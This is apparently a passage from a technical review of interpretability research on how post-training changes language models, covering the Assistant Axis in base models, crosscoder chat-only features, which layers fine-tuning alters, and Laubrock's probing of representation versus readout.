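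Ordinary conversation also moves a model along the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions, which human writers also often answer with numbered steps, kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional confessions and questions about the model's own consciousness moved them away from it. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position.

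### The same axis in base models

Under the persona selection model, post-training selects a character the base model already had. If that is right, the axis should have a similar meaning before post-training. The researchers checked this in their sentence-completion test by steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from the post-trained versions.

Three of the sentence openings were about purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about character, such as "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them.

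Steering towards the assistant made both base models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants, coaches and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's self-descriptions became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

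A direction created by post-training would be unlikely to affect a base model so consistently. The result is therefore good evidence that part of the assistant's character comes from helpful people in the pretraining text.

The researchers' other conclusion, that post-training added the link to being an AI, is less secure because the prompt "My job is to" strongly favours a human occupation. The final categories for purpose did not include an AI speaker, but the researchers chose them after summarising the completions, so AI speakers were probably rare. The test also covers only two model families, and some of the helpful professionals in the completions could have come from chatbot text in the models' unpublished pretraining data. Running the test on LLaMA 1 and Vicuna would largely remove that possibility.

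The openings also limit which parts of assistant style the test can detect. A sentence about one's job can reveal framing and tone, but it doesn't call for a heading or a list.

In another comparison, the base version of Gemma read the answers its post-trained version had written in each role. The leading component was nearly the same in both versions, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters when it reads them. The comparison doesn't show which character it would produce when writing. Some of the similarity is also expected because both versions read the same text.

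### Features that only the chat model seems to have

The Assistant Axis depends on a list of roles that researchers drew up in advance. A crosscoder instead learns its own set of features from the activations, and learns one shared set for two models. A feature is a direction that is active on only a few inputs, which often makes it possible to say what it stands for, such as a user telling a joke. For an input *x*, each feature *j* has one strength *f*ⱼ but a separate direction *d*ⱼ in each model:

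$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The two *b* terms are constants. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations needs a direction of some length in each. If it helps only with the chat model, its base direction can shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compared the two lengths with a score:

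$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Features with scores near 1 looked like concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that seemed to be chat-only were not. The original method penalises long directions to keep few features active at once, and this causes two errors. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder can lower its penalty by setting the base direction to zero and leaving the concept out of its reconstruction of that model. It may also store one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't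 discourage this, because it is the same for one feature with two directions as for two features with one direction each. The researchers also found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, they checked how well each supposedly chat-only direction could reconstruct the base model's activations. A direction that belongs only to the chat model should barely help. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no length penalty, and most of its chat-only features passed.

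Minder and colleagues describe several of these features. Some activate on different kinds of harmful request, and others activate when the user makes a false claim or asks for a response of a certain length. One activates on questions about the model's own experiences, reaching 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". These features relate more closely to framing and refusal than to layout.

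The features also affect what the model writes. The researchers added the chat-specific features to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the most chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the least specific half closed 6%. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured, so its features are far from a complete account of what chat training changed.

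About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. This helps explain why Šekrst's models lost most of their self-description without the template.

The researchers acknowledge that even the improved method can misclassify a concept the base model already has as new. This can happen when the two models use the concept on different inputs, because the method gives each feature a single strength for both models. The count of chat-only features is therefore an upper limit on how many of the features found are new. Another limitation is that the detailed results come from the middle layer of one small model.

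### Which layers fine-tuning changes

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models, none of which had been through preference training. One measure compared how two models arrange the same texts in activation space, with a score of 1 meaning the same arrangement. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 at the last. The researchers also fine-tuned models themselves and found that the weights changed most in the final layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change there was about twice as large as in the early layers.

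Retraining only the output layer recovered much of Llama 2's chat behaviour. This does not establish that SFT mainly adjusts how a model words its answers, because the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most. When the researchers trained only one fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, away from both ends, the model solved 37.5% of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they trained all layers with the same technique. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model's layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

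*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports the same pattern. Weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with improved performance. Both sets of experiments measured ability, not style, so the final layers could still matter for formatting and tone.

### Reading out what a model represents

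A model can represent something internally without using it in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether post-training changes the representation or its use, which he calls the readout. He compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a German text was by a person or an AI, and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

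For each judgement, Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from a model's activations. He then compared the probe with the model's own preference between the two possible answers. The table gives his measure of sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a model tends to get the order backwards. The maximum is 4.54 for statements and 3.73 for summaries.

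| Judgement | Model | Probe | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Human or AI textbook summary | OLMo 2 7B | 2.36 to 3.73 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Human or AI textbook summary | Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.36 to 3.73 | 0.43 | −0.04 |

(The probe range for summaries covers all the models tested.)

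SFT made the models much better at judging negated statements and worse at recognising AI text, although the probes did well on both tasks before and after post-training. OLMo 2's SFT data had 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, and Laubrock found none asking whether an AI had written a text. That may explain why the two judgements changed in opposite directions, though comparing two datasets can't prove it.

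He also located the change by copying activations between the base and SFT versions. With the textbook summaries, replacing the summary's activations at layer 16 of 32 made no difference, but replacing those for the question and the answer cue that followed transferred the whole change. By that layer, SFT had changed how the model used the summary to answer, not how it represented the summary.

Results from the lower layers are hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT affects only the final wording. In OLMo 2, putting the SFT version's layer 12 activations for a negated statement into the base model reproduced 82% of the improvement, even though the base model did all the later processing. SFT had therefore changed the representation of the statement itself. In hybrids that combined layers from different versions of Apertus, the weights of the first eight layers were enough to carry over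 the effect on textbook summaries. These hybrids sometimes did worse than either original model, so the experiment can't show exactly where the change arises.

To test the role of training data, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news. The labels raised sensitivity on local newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. Features that mark news as AI-written were apparently more typical of human writing in the chat messages.

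He then trained a probe on the news texts in the base model and applied it to the chat messages. The fine-tuned model's answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores. Classifiers based only on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well. The labels had therefore taught the model to use a distinction it already represented. A few examples of assistant style could likewise teach a model to use its existing representation of a helpful expert, but Laubrock's task required one-word answers, so it can't test this directly.

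### Existing structure and new structure

Selection explains the character results best. The Assistant Axis already had a related meaning in two base models, and Laubrock's news labels show that a small training set can put an existing representation to a new use. The small changes in most of OLMo 2's layers are also compatible with selection but are weaker evidence. Laubrock warns that this similarity measure is too high when there are fewer texts than dimensions, as there generally were in these experiments. A small change in activations can also have a large effect on an answer.

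The chat template is the clearest case of post-training building something new. A base model has normally learned little about the template's special tokens, so post-training has to create the link between them and the assistant's behaviour, even if that behaviour draws entirely on concepts the base model already had. Post-training also changes how OLMo 2 represents negated statements, which goes beyond selecting a character, although this change concerns logic rather than style.

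The chat-specific refusal features could fit either theory. An internal pattern taken from a chat version of Gemma 2 also produced refusals in its base version, which suggests that at least some of the refusal mechanism existed before chat training. We can't determine from crosscoders whether chat training added to that mechanism or only made it respond to new requests.

If post-training also changes the predictor itself, as Nguyen suggested it might, the base and post-trained versions of a model should differ even while processing the user's words. Laubrock found little difference in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, where the similarity was 0.97 or more, but in two Gemma 3 models it was typically only about 0.8. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also showed the bias towards harmless requests on the user's turn that Nguyen reported. Whether post-training changes the predictor may therefore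 depend on the model family, but nobody has yet measured both the similarity and the bias in the same experiment.
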